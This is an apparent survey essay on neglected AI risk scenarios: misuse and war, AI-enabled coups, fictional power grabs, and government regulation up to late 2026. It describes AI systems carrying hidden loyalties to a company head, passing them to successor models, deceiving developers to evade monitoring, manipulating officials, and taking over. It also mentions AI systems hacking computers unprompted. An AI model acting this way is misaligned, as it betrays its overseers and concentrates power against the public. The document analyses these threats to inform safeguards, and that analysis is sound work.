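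| Non-anthropocentric disasters | Life looks acceptable, but the future is far worse than it could be, for example because animals go on suffering | Not rated | Not rated |

This scheme puts terrorists under decay, because its war category covers only weapons used in war. It puts leaders who seize power mostly under totalitarianism. In "21st Century Visigoths", one of the report's thirteen short scenarios, persuasive AI helps terrorists recruit scientists, and weapons of mass destruction spread to so many people that society can never be safe again. In another, "The 60 Second War", the United States and China fight over Taiwan with drone swarms, engineered diseases and new nuclear weapons.

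Martin considers war the biggest threat overall, partly because new technology has so often made wars worse. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* adds that software-based dangers may be more urgent than drones, which depend on hardware. It also suggests that automated military command might prevent some catastrophes by making decisions more careful, but could also speed up escalation.

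In a 2019 survey, researchers estimated the probabilities of different AI disasters. Going by the medians, war, misuse and "other" together received about 40 per cent of the probability, half of it for "other". The researchers had little confidence in their answers (a median of 2 out of 7), but they evidently took war and misuse seriously, so disbelief is a poor explanation for why stories about them were rare.

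### A job for existing guardians?

Many people in AI safety may have thought that misuse was a real risk but that someone was already responsible for dealing with it. *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?*, an answer to a common question on LessWrong, compares AI to fire, which can cook dinner or burn down a village. It assigns preventing misuse to AI governance and then discusses accidents, which it says could be particularly bad when an AI pursues its own goals.

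Nielsen calls a version of this argument the best sceptical response to fears about AI-assisted terrorism. Police, intelligence agencies and controls on laboratory equipment already exist, and societies usually fix the problems that new technology causes as they arise. He expects this to work in the short term, but doubts it will keep working if AI advances faster than institutions can adapt, or if someone discovers a weapon that is cheap to make and very hard to defend against.

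Evidence from 2025 and 2026 partly supports both sides. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports in its coverage of the 2026 International AI Safety Report that underground marketplaces sell ready-made AI tools and AI-generated ransomware. This fits the prediction by Brundage and colleagues that AI would let more people carry out attacks, since criminals who can buy a finished tool don't need to know how to build one. These marketplaces are evidence of demand, but not of how many attacks succeed or how much damage they do. AI systems have also broken into real computers without anyone asking them to, which is a separate problem.

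*It's 2030 and we fucked up*, from July 2026, describes cyberattacks as commonplace and attacks with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons as very rare. So far this looks like the kind of security problem the guardians are used to. But we can't infer much about rare disasters from a short quiet period, because even with a risk of 5 per cent a year, there would be about a 90 per cent chance of two years without one. AI companies' safety frameworks also cover catastrophic misuse, which suggests the companies don't want to leave it entirely to the police.

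### Ideas that writers kept to themselves

Some writers also worried about giving attackers ideas. Hendrycks and colleagues say they kept their bioterrorism story somewhat vague for this reason.

The worry has some basis. Nielsen recounts that Ted Taylor, a leading American nuclear weapons designer, told the writer John McPhee there was a way to make a bomb so simple that he didn't want to describe it. After McPhee published the remark in a book, at least two people worked out plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built them. Learning that a simple method existed was enough to make people look for one, even though Taylor hadn't described it.

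The risk of helping terrorists is a good reason to leave out technical details, but a weaker reason to leave out the criminals. Marius Hobbhahn's story describes the release of a man-made virus at Dubai airport without explaining how to make it. A writer could also spend most of a misuse story on the doctors, the detectives and the company whose model leaked, which would give terrorists no instructions.

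### When the user's intentions stop mattering

The reason most specific to alignment researchers is that a sufficiently powerful misaligned AI would make its user's intentions irrelevant. If it obeyed neither of them, a terrorist's request for a plague and a doctor's request for a cure could end in the same takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, hold that the outcome would be the same whoever built the AI.

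Martin partly agrees. He says misuse becomes the main concern only if AI advances gradually enough for people to remain in charge for years, and if it is aligned enough, or has little enough independence, to mostly do what they want. He saw early evidence for both conditions in the AI tools companies were already selling.

Even someone who rejects those assumptions for the long run may have to accept them for the next few years. *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, a forum post, argues that people can do harm with AI well before it can have plans of its own. For example, a person can already use an image generator to hurt someone, even though the generator can't plot against anyone. The post concludes that we will have to deal with harmful users before we face the alignment problem.

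Misuse could also happen after alignment succeeds. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats it as a separate catastrophic risk, and warns that a society might prevent it for a while but suffer it later, when the technology, institutions or people involved change. A story that ends when engineers build an AI that does what its users want leaves open who will be using it twenty years later.

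## Could people, instead of AI systems, be the ones who seize power?

If AI becomes good enough to replace soldiers and officials, a small group could use it to take over a country without persuading many others to help. This would look much like the takeover in a typical alignment failure story, except that the AI would take power on somebody's behalf. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, published a story with this plot in 2017, but the most thorough account of the danger came only in 2025.

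### Why coups have needed so many people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that even dictators depend on other people to carry the guns, run the ministries and keep the economy going. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but military coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

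In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain why that expectation matters. Soldiers mostly want to avoid killing each other and to end up on the winning side. A plotter therefore has to convince them all that the coup has already succeeded, which is why plotters seize radio stations. Some call the senior commanders to a meeting, announce that everyone present has agreed, and wait to see whether anybody objects. A coup can succeed with a tenth of the army if the rest can't tell what their colleagues think.

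A head of state can also stage an executive coup by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists until no check on the leader's power remains. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. Even this kind of coup needs officials who will carry out orders, and usually an ideology that keeps supporters loyal.

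AI workers could remove the need for both. Forethought considers systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, along with robots that can fully replace soldiers. It estimates that by 2030 a company might be able to run millions or billions of copies of such an AI. Coup leaders would not have to convince robot soldiers that the coup would succeed, and strikes would achieve little if machines did the strikers' jobs. Forethought says repeatedly that all this requires AI far beyond the systems of 2025.

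### Loyal machines and exclusive access

Forethought's three risk factors are AI that is openly loyal to an institution's leaders, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems.

Open loyalty could arise without anyone planning a coup. In one of the report's short scenarios, an army buys AI-controlled robots while tensions with a rival are rising. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, wants the robots to obey orders. Their developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which takes priority.

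A better rule is hard to write because leaders do have legitimate authority. A robot that refuses illegal orders still needs a way to decide what to do in a constitutional crisis, when the president and the courts disagree about what is legal. Human soldiers have sometimes settled such questions by refusing to fire. Davidson told AXRP that an army of robots loyal to the president might even be lawful under the current text of the US Constitution, though clearly against its intention.

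An AI with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve the institution that runs it while secretly serving somebody else. Forethought considers the head of a leading AI company the most likely beneficiary. If AI systems did most of the company's research, each generation could pass the loyalty on to the next without any employee knowing, and some of these systems might end up in military equipment. Researchers have trained models to deceive users about their intentions, but so far the deception has been basic and easy to discover.

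Davidson is unsure whether hidden loyalties would give anyone control of a whole army. Hundreds of different AI systems might run its equipment, and the military would be looking for foreign sabotage anyway. Somebody might also test an old copy of a model five years later and expose the plot. A president who demands open loyalty doesn't have to hide it, which Davidson considers a reason an executive coup might be easier than a corporate one.

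A company's advantage is that it has its own strongest AI by default. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, those months could give a company an enormous lead. Fewer people within the company might also have access as AI replaces researchers and security rules shut out other staff, while the chief executive insists on unrestricted use.

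Arms manufacturers make powerful weapons, but Davidson knows of none that has staged a coup. A manufacturer would need soldiers, whom the state trains, and would have to conspire with other companies, because armies buy from many suppliers. Autonomous weapons could remove the need for soldiers, and a single dominant AI developer would not need other companies' help.

A small-scale example of exclusive access came in 2026, when Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos because it considered the model too dangerous for public release. According to the forum post *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave the model to companies such as Apple and JP Morgan Chase so that they could fix weaknesses in their software before attackers found them. The post calls the restriction sensible but objects that one private company was deciding who could defend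 themselves, with no agreed rules for choosing. This is some way from a coup, since hacking skill gives someone control of an army only if machines make up much of it. The post also expects rival companies to catch up, which would end Anthropic's exclusive access but let more small groups obtain the same tools.

Forethought describes a scenario that combines all three dangers. In it, the American government merges its AI projects in 2030 and puts Dr Nathan Reeves in charge. Reeves replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and these systems make the next generations secretly loyal to him. The army adopts drones and tanks built on this technology. When the president escalates a conflict abroad, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

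Davidson ranks AI-enabled coups above AI-assisted bioterrorism. Very few people want everybody to die, but many want more power, and some of them already run governments or companies. Only a handful of people may ever be in a position to seize a major country with AI, but each could be far more likely to try than a randomly chosen biologist is to start a plague.

### The same plot with a different winner

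When Davidson announced the report, he compared its threat model with a basic one for AI takeover.

| Step | AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People develop superhuman AI | People develop superhuman AI |
| 2 | The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
| 3 | The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group |

Whether an AI seizes power itself or helps people do so, it might hack weapons, manipulate officials or build a secret army, and a government might deploy it too quickly because a rival country is doing so. Some defences work against both threats. An auditor who searches a model for hidden aims can find them whether a person put them there or they arose by accident in training.

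An AI takeover and a human coup differ in who gains power, but the bigger difference is that an AI takeover happens because alignment fails, while a plotter who wants to stay in charge needs alignment to succeed, at least well enough for the AI to obey one person. This may help explain why alignment researchers wrote so few coup stories, because many of their stories assume that nobody can reliably control the AI.

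### From the Omega Team to the Oversight Committee

Tegmark's story is the prologue to the book *Life 3.0*, and Nautilus magazine published it as *The Last Invention of Man* (2017). A company's chief executive picks a secret group of idealistic researchers, the Omega Team, to build an AI called Prometheus. By the evening of its first day, Prometheus has redesigned itself several times and can do small online jobs under false names, and the team is soon earning about $1 million a day. They don't trust its goals, so they keep it off the internet and act on its advice themselves.

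The Omegas then start a film company, which earns more than $100 million a day after three months. They use the money to set up free news channels. They first win viewers' trust and then, about two years after the launch of Prometheus, start trying to change viewers' minds. Parties that support the Omegas' programme of tax cuts, open borders and smaller armies win landslides in country after country. An alliance of Omega companies gradually replaces governments, providing better schools and services than they do. The few dictators who resist fall to coups or uprisings. The story ends with a single power running the planet, and Tegmark asks what its plan is.

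Prometheus never escapes, so any danger comes from the people who control it, even though most voters think their lives are getting better. The Omegas also avoid needing knowing accomplices without replacing everyone with machines. They employ engineers, journalists and screenwriters around the world who have no idea whom they work for. This suggests that someone plotting to seize power may be able to rely on deceived people instead of loyal robots.

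In *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, a similar concentration of power comes about almost by accident. In October 2027, the White House fears both OpenBrain's AI and OpenBrain itself. It extends its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government employees. It also considers replacing the chief executive, but backs down after the company's employees protest.

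In the less bad ending of AI 2027, researchers build a superintelligence aligned to senior company and government officials. The scenario's online summary calls this a committee takeover. The committee releases the AI to the public, and an age of prosperity begins. The summary gives no reason for the committee's good behaviour beyond the word "thankfully". Humanity avoids a misaligned ruler but still depends on the committee's members to use their power well. Since the committee gets its power through a government contract, readers could reasonably disagree about whether this counts as a power grab.

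*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) rewrote the scenario to give OpenBrain's chief executive sole control. He fears the government will push him aside, so he has an AI assistant make the company's systems secretly loyal to him. When the Oversight Committee starts work, a few members consider taking more power for themselves, but the AI talks them out of it. Rival companies suspect the AI's secret loyalty and demand to check it, but their own weaker systems find nothing.

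The chief executive could stage a military coup, but instead he fills the president's staff with his own people. He rules like a Japanese shogun, with the president as a powerless emperor. Chinese diplomats settle matters with him before they meet the president. The public enjoys peace and new medicines, and people joke about his dominance at first, then come to accept it.

The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, published the story with its members' guesses about how likely such an outcome is. They put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at 2 to 20 per cent, assuming no AI takeover. Someone who considers AI takeover 50 per cent likely would halve those figures to get the overall chance.

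The story needs one company to have a commanding lead. It also assumes that developers can give an AI the goals they intend and that others can't confidently check its goals. The team points out that these last two assumptions are in tension, since developers who can't identify an AI's goals will struggle to give it the right ones. It considers the first of those two quite possibly false. Its later plan for a slower race, *AI 2040*, still lists concentrated AI power among the problems to solve, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

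### A council that nobody has to overthrow

*Extreme power concentration*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a scenario that needs no secret plot at the start. In 2029 a company called Apex AI automates AI research. The American government fears that China will overtake it, so it puts all the country's AI development under an Oversight Council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

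By 2032 AI companies pay most federal taxes. The president tries to block Apex's merger with a rival, which would give the combined company 60 per cent of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models then predict collapse if he goes ahead, and his proposal fails. The merging companies also built citizens' AI advisers, so citizens who ask about the merger are told that it is in the national interest. By 2035 the executives could openly take over the council, but they have no reason to, since it already decides in their favour.

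80,000 Hours uses the scenario to introduce three routes to extreme concentration of power. One is a power grab, in which people use AI to seize an existing institution, as in Forethought's coups. Another is economic, in which institutions become weak or irrelevant. Governments have a selfish reason to keep citizens healthy and educated, because healthy, educated people produce more and pay more tax. They would lose that reason if nearly all their revenue came from a few AI companies. The economic route overlaps with gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence without anyone deliberately taking it.

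A country or company might also outgrow everybody else. Suppose a country with a quarter of world output grows by 30 per cent a year while the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent. After 25 years it would have more than 99 per cent of the total. The calculation assumes that nobody copies its technology or shares in its growth throughout that time, and 80,000 Hours itself considers this route quite speculative.

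The third route is to interfere with what people can know, which 80,000 Hours calls epistemic interference. Companies may hide what their AI can do. Events may move so fast that only people with the best AI can follow them. AI advisers may be slightly biased towards the company that trained them, whether or not anybody intended it. This route is the least studied, and 80,000 Hours doubts that it would be enough on its own. It would mainly stop people from noticing the other two routes in time to resist.

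All three routes occur in the Omega story, written eight years earlier. The film company provides the money, the news channels shape what voters believe, and the alliance takes over from governments. The experts 80,000 Hours consulted disagree about which route matters most.

### Would the AI give the power back?

If nobody knows how to align a superhuman AI, a would-be dictator who relies on one may end up with nothing. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, hoped that this would deter plotters. An AI taught to hide its loyalty from everyone else might also be able to hide its true loyalty from its master. Somebody who is 95 per cent sure of the AI's loyalty would be accepting a one-in-twenty chance of starting an AI takeover, and the heads of AI companies have less reason to take that risk because they already have comfortable lives.

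Davidson was not convinced that the risk of misalignment would deter a company from giving its AI a secret loyalty. A company that plans to put its AI into offices and armies everywhere has already accepted that risk, and he didn't see why adding a secret loyalty would make it much larger. He conceded that a plotter would want to push the AI into the military faster than rival companies would, so a company that took misalignment seriously would have a reason to hold back.

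A president would be foolish to stage a coup with robots he knew were misaligned, but he could go ahead with an AI that only seemed aligned, which is the kind alignment researchers mostly worry about. The coup would succeed, and the AI might get rid of the president later. The AI Futures Project notes that a loyal AI and one exploiting its master would look basically the same from outside until the end.

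Unsolved alignment is therefore a weak protection against people using AI to seize power. It would deter cautious people who understand the problem, but those who go ahead will tend to be the most confident, including those whose confidence is misplaced. It also wouldn't help a country that had already lost its government.

### Rule by people or rule by a misaligned AI

Davidson ranks AI-enabled coups second to AI takeover in overall importance, but first as a problem to work on, because they get less attention. He has also argued that rule by one person might be even worse than rule by a misaligned AI. This is consistent with ranking coups second if he thinks they are less likely than AI takeover.

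80,000 Hours gives several reasons to fear a human ruler. People who are willing to seize a country will often have other bad traits. Those who begin with good intentions have little reason to keep them once nobody can remove them. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. Its leaders were mortal and had foreign enemies, but a government run by AI could preserve a dictator's values indefinitely, and it would have no foreign enemies if it ruled the whole world.

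There are also reasons to expect a human ruler to be milder. A ruler with superintelligent AI could make everybody rich while giving up almost nothing. Much repression exists to keep rulers in power, so a ruler who could never lose power would have less reason to repress people, though spite and fanaticism would remain as motives. 80,000 Hours doesn't find these points very persuasive. But even a selfish human might want other people around, whereas the AI in the race ending of *AI 2027* kills everyone.

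Davidson argued that human takeover would deserve more work even if it were only a tenth as bad as AI takeover. A commenter on the report objected that this ratio could support the opposite conclusion. Suppose AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future and human takeover would destroy a tenth of it. If a successful coup also ended the race to build dangerous AI, it would cause less expected loss than no coup whenever the chance of AI takeover without a coup was above 10 per cent.

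Another commenter replied that a coup leader keeps power only if the AI obeys, and an obedient AI is evidence that alignment has gone fairly well. For example, suppose the chance of AI takeover is 30 per cent overall, but only 5 per cent in cases where a coup leader would stay in control. In those cases, a coup replaces an expected loss of 5 per cent with a loss of 10 per cent. The attempt could also make AI takeover easier, because the coup leader has to trust the AI and can't ask other people to supervise it when most of them oppose the plan.

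The reply seems right about coups inside a country that is far ahead in AI. It is weaker if a close foreign rival is still racing, or if a misaligned AI finds it useful to keep a human figurehead for a few years, since that supposed dictator would have prevented nothing.

### Safeguards in somebody else's hands

Forethought proposes rules for what AI may do, technical measures to enforce them, and ways to spread access and oversight among several groups. It matches its suggestions for coups that use military AI to specific dangers.

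| Danger | How someone would take power | Suggested safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| A bad chain of command | Military AI obeys one leader, even when the orders are illegal | No single person commands enough machines to stage a coup |
| Hidden loyalties | Military AI secretly serves an outsider | Independent audits, and AI from several suppliers |
| Hacking | Someone with far stronger AI takes over the army's machines | Defenders use strong AI to fix weaknesses first |
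| A secret army | Automated factories build weapons without human workers | Close government oversight of weapons development |

A leader strong enough to stage a coup may also be strong enough to cancel these measures. Forethought answers that many people would seize power only if they had an easy chance, so removing the chance could stop most attempts. It also hopes that contracts between AI companies and governments will help, because a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms by itself. A government can still refuse those terms, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

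Some safeguards reduce one risk but increase another. More government control over AI companies makes a corporate coup harder but an executive coup easier. Giving more people the strongest AI prevents anyone from having exclusive access, but it also makes criminals more capable. When a system is too dangerous to release publicly, Forethought's compromise is to share it with auditors, legislators and a wider group of staff.

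Warning people about coups might also encourage coups. 80,000 Hours worries about a scramble for power, in which people try to seize control because they think everyone else is about to. One commenter on Forethought's report suggested considering a cynical scenario in which leaders respond to such warnings by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies and speeding up the race with China.

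The stories give the people who seize power believable motives. The Omegas go ahead because they think somebody less idealistic will otherwise get there first, and Kastner's chief executive acts because he fears the government. Founders of real AI companies have had similar worries. The AI Futures Project quotes an email in which Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that one of the company's goals was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that both he and the recipient feared Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create one. Sutskever also warned against a structure that would let the recipient become a dictator instead. Fear of a rival's power was therefore part of the case for founding OpenAI, but it also led at least one founder to ask for limits on his own side.

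80,000 Hours recommends focusing on work that a plotter would find hard to use, such as audits and disclosure rules, rather than on detailed accounts of how to seize power. That seems sensible, though audits still depend on who appoints the auditors.

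## Would governments and regulators stand by?

Governments have paid much more attention to AI than many alignment failure stories led readers to expect. But as of early December 2026, only a few of their measures were binding on AI companies, and there was little evidence that any had made the most powerful systems safer.

In November 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett complained that stories about AI risk tend to assume an "inattentive humanity". In these stories, people miss the danger until it is too late, or see it and do little, unless a few safety researchers take drastic action. Barnett thought events had already proved the assumption wrong.

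### Would people forget an AI disaster?

Barnett took an example from Marius Hobbhahn's *The next decades might be wild*. People in that story worry about incidents such as the release of a man-made virus, but forget them as quickly as "an oil spill in the 2010s". Hobbhahn reasons that people still follow the news as they did before the technology changed, so an incident that causes billions of dollars of damage holds their attention for only a few days, until a politician or a celebrity does something newsworthy.

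Stefan Schubert, another researcher, found this implausible. People understand oil spills, and one leaking tanker doesn't make them expect worse leaks next year. Damage from a new and poorly understood technology that becomes more powerful every year would worry them much more. Schubert also thought Hobbhahn overrated economic incentives, underrated the strength of governments, and gave weak reasons for expecting their response to be misdirected.

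Schubert pointed out that public concern about AI is fairly independent of the government's power to control AI companies. The public could be terrified of AI while its government was too weak to control the companies, or a strong government could ignore AI because voters didn't care. Hobbhahn was pessimistic about both the public and the government.

Barnett thought that the events of 2023 supported Schubert's view. President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain held an international summit, Congress held a hearing, leading AI scientists signed a statement that mentioned extinction, and there was an open letter calling for a pause. All this happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had barely affected the economy. Barnett attributed this response to the sudden progress of language models, not to lobbying by safety researchers.

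Leaving governments out made more sense in older stories about a fast takeoff. In a 2011 debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky described the usual picture as "a brain in a box in a basement", in which officials would have nothing to regulate until the end. By 2023, Barnett considered this scenario very unlikely because AI was improving publicly over years, so people would have time to study each model's failures and listen to experts.

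Barnett also gave a 60 to 90 per cent chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had told him not to expect rules with tests that could withstand deceptive alignment, in which an AI only pretends to share its developers' goals. Testers might put a model in a realistic simulation, or get it "drunk" by altering its weights and then question it. They might also use a second model as a lie detector, look for hidden motives in the model's internal workings, or create many slightly different copies, hoping that an honest one exposes the rest.

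Barnett didn't claim that any of these tests was foolproof. He worried more about hasty, badly designed laws than about having no laws. His example was a 1998 American copyright law that banned breaking digital locks even when the person infringed no copyright. Some critics think the law discouraged research on cryptography.

His charge is only partly fair to the best-known stories, in which officials do notice and act but rarely change the ending.

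### Attention is not competence

One commenter told Barnett that their real disagreement was about how hard alignment is. The commenter argued that bridge inspectors can do useful work because engineers know why bridges fail, but nobody understands AI systems nearly that well. The commenter would therefore stay alarmed under almost any regulation short of a halt. Barnett accepted that ordinary regulation would fail if alignment were hard enough, but he saw no strong evidence that it was.

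Yudkowsky and Nate Soares blame a different problem, which is that policymakers and the AI industry each expect the other to act. In *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say they often meet policymakers in Washington who think the companies have their AI under control, while people in the industry tell them that regulation will fix the problem. Each group can therefore pay attention and still do nothing. They add that, as of August 2025, no government had mustered "anything approaching a serious response".

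A sensible rule could also come too late. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, according to an interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). If he is right and Congress requires deception tests in 2034, Barnett's forecast will have been correct, but the tests may not help anyone. Barnett's optimism therefore depends on gradual AI progress as well as attentive governments.

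### What governments did from 2023 to 2026

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Three days later he signed another order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (cited in House Science Committee, 2026).

The European Union went further with its AI Act, which became law in 2024. Since August 2025, the act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which lists loss of control among the risks they should assess.

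In September 2025 California passed SB 53, which took effect the following January. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state. One kind of reportable incident, close to Barnett's concern, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. But the law lets companies choose their own tests.

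The federal government meanwhile tried to stop states from regulating AI. A December 2025 order set up a process for identifying state AI policies to challenge and linked that process to federal grants, according to the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year*. The next month, the Justice Department created a task force solely to challenge state AI laws.

Then the federal government partly reversed course. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets officials examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. Participation is voluntary, Newsday (2026) reported. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days, but Trump delayed signing it after the industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). In September a coalition was still asking the White House to publish its framework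 for these reviews. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that Congress needed to see the framework before writing its own rules.

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The accord had no dates until December, when the companies met the White House's AI task force and agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes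 that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). Lawmakers have also circulated a discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act*, which covers catastrophic risks from AI models. China's economic planning agency promised in November to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to Ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026).

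| Measure | Binding on companies? | Main demand | Limit on its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 | Yes | Report safety tests of the largest models | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Yes | Test the most powerful models and reduce large-scale risks | Developers do most of the testing themselves |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Yes | Publish safety plans and report critical incidents | Companies choose their own tests |
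| Trump's order, June 2026 | No | Let officials examine models before release | Companies may decline |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | Hire auditors and set internal standards | Nobody has to finish an audit by a set date |
| Sanders-Casar bill, September 2026 | Only if it passes | Stop building superintelligence | Congress has not passed it |
| China's legislative plan, November 2026 | Not yet | Meet safety standards throughout a system's life | Officials have still to write the law |

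### How the forecast is doing

Barnett was right that AI would get governments' attention. Politicians in Washington, Brussels, Sacramento and Beijing have taken up AI safety, and Trump revived a kind of review that he had abolished 17 months earlier. This fits Schubert's view better than Hobbhahn's, since alarming news about AI changed policy instead of being forgotten within days. The blogger thezvi writes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the American government's response to Anthropic's Mythos model would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier.

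Barnett's record on binding rules is mixed. The United States has no federal requirement to test models for deception, and SB 53 requires companies to report some deception without specifying how to look for it. The forecast has eight years left. If such a rule were equally likely to arrive each year, three years without one should lower the forecast from 60 to 90 per cent to about 49 to 81 per cent. But Barnett expects regulation to become stricter as AI improves. On that view, a rule is more likely to arrive in the later years, so its absence so far is weaker evidence against the forecast.

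There is hardly any evidence yet on whether these measures change what companies do. Showing an effect would require an example of a company that tested more thoroughly, delayed a release or changed a model because of one of them. The first deadlines under the accord haven't passed. Europe and California have had binding rules for longer, but a company that publishes a safety plan may be describing what it already did.

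The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan complained in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, written shortly before the June order, that even popular ideas such as transparency and auditing had led to no concrete federal action. They blamed decades of accumulated vetoes and procedures. An American president can issue an order alone, but protecting hospitals and power grids from AI-assisted hackers takes legislation, money and cooperation between agencies. They feared that governments that neglect this ordinary work will later turn to emergency powers, which cost more and work less well.

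### When the state wants fewer limits

Emergency powers can also be used against a company's own safety rules. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the department's AI contracts permit any lawful use. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree, and Anthropic refused. This account comes from the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

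On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought the military had a reasonable worry, because it can't let a supplier hold a kill switch over technology it relies on. But he objected that the military threatened to destroy Anthropic's business when it could have bought from somebody else.

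The courts have disagreed about the case. In August, a federal court in California found a parallel designation under a different law to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude, saying the department had "ample support" for its security concerns. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

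On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

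The dispute supports Schubert's claim that governments are stronger than Hobbhahn supposed. It is much less encouraging for Barnett, because the government used its strength to remove limits on using AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Those limits also matter to anyone worried about coups by people already in office. Four days after the appeals ruling, Anthropic signed the White House accord with the same administration. A government can evidently promote AI safety and punish a company for its restrictions in the same week, which few of the famous stories depict.

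Other companies were more willing to work with the military. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

### A story in which states take charge

Governments are the main characters in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Kokotajlo and five co-authors published in July 2026. They call it the least bad plan they know of. It covers several dangers that earlier stories neglected. On the Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo ranked loss of control first among the problems the plan should solve, followed by concentration of power, a third world war, job losses, and terrorists with biological weapons.

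In the story, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the winner has to choose among five plans.

| Plan | What the American government does |
|---|---|
| D | Lets its companies race to superintelligence |
| C | Slows them by a few months while keeping ahead of China |
| B | Slows them and also holds China back, perhaps by sabotage or military strikes |
| A | Makes a deal with China to go slowly, with checks on both sides |
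| S | Agrees with China to shut development down |

Plan A has four principles. The countries gain time by banning rapid AI self-improvement. They make research transparent by publishing how companies train their models, though not the models' weights. They spread AI widely, so that several companies in several countries reach the same level. And they keep the arrangement reversible, so that if the deal breaks down, the world is roughly where it started.

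*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) describes a plan that does not require the two countries to trust each other. Only a few companies can design or make advanced chips, so the two governments tell them to sell only to licensed customers. Inspectors then trace existing chips, most of which are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide. The article reports an estimate that this would find 98.5 per cent of them. Governments move these chips to licensed sites where each side can inspect the other's work. The article also reports a calculation that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than ten years to give its owner a decisive advantage.

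The world then develops AI more slowly, pausing in the mid-2030s at systems about as capable as top human experts. Researchers use these systems to work on alignment until superintelligence arrives. Daily life still changes very quickly. By 2036 or 2037 only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs, and countries have to limit their economies to doubling once a year.

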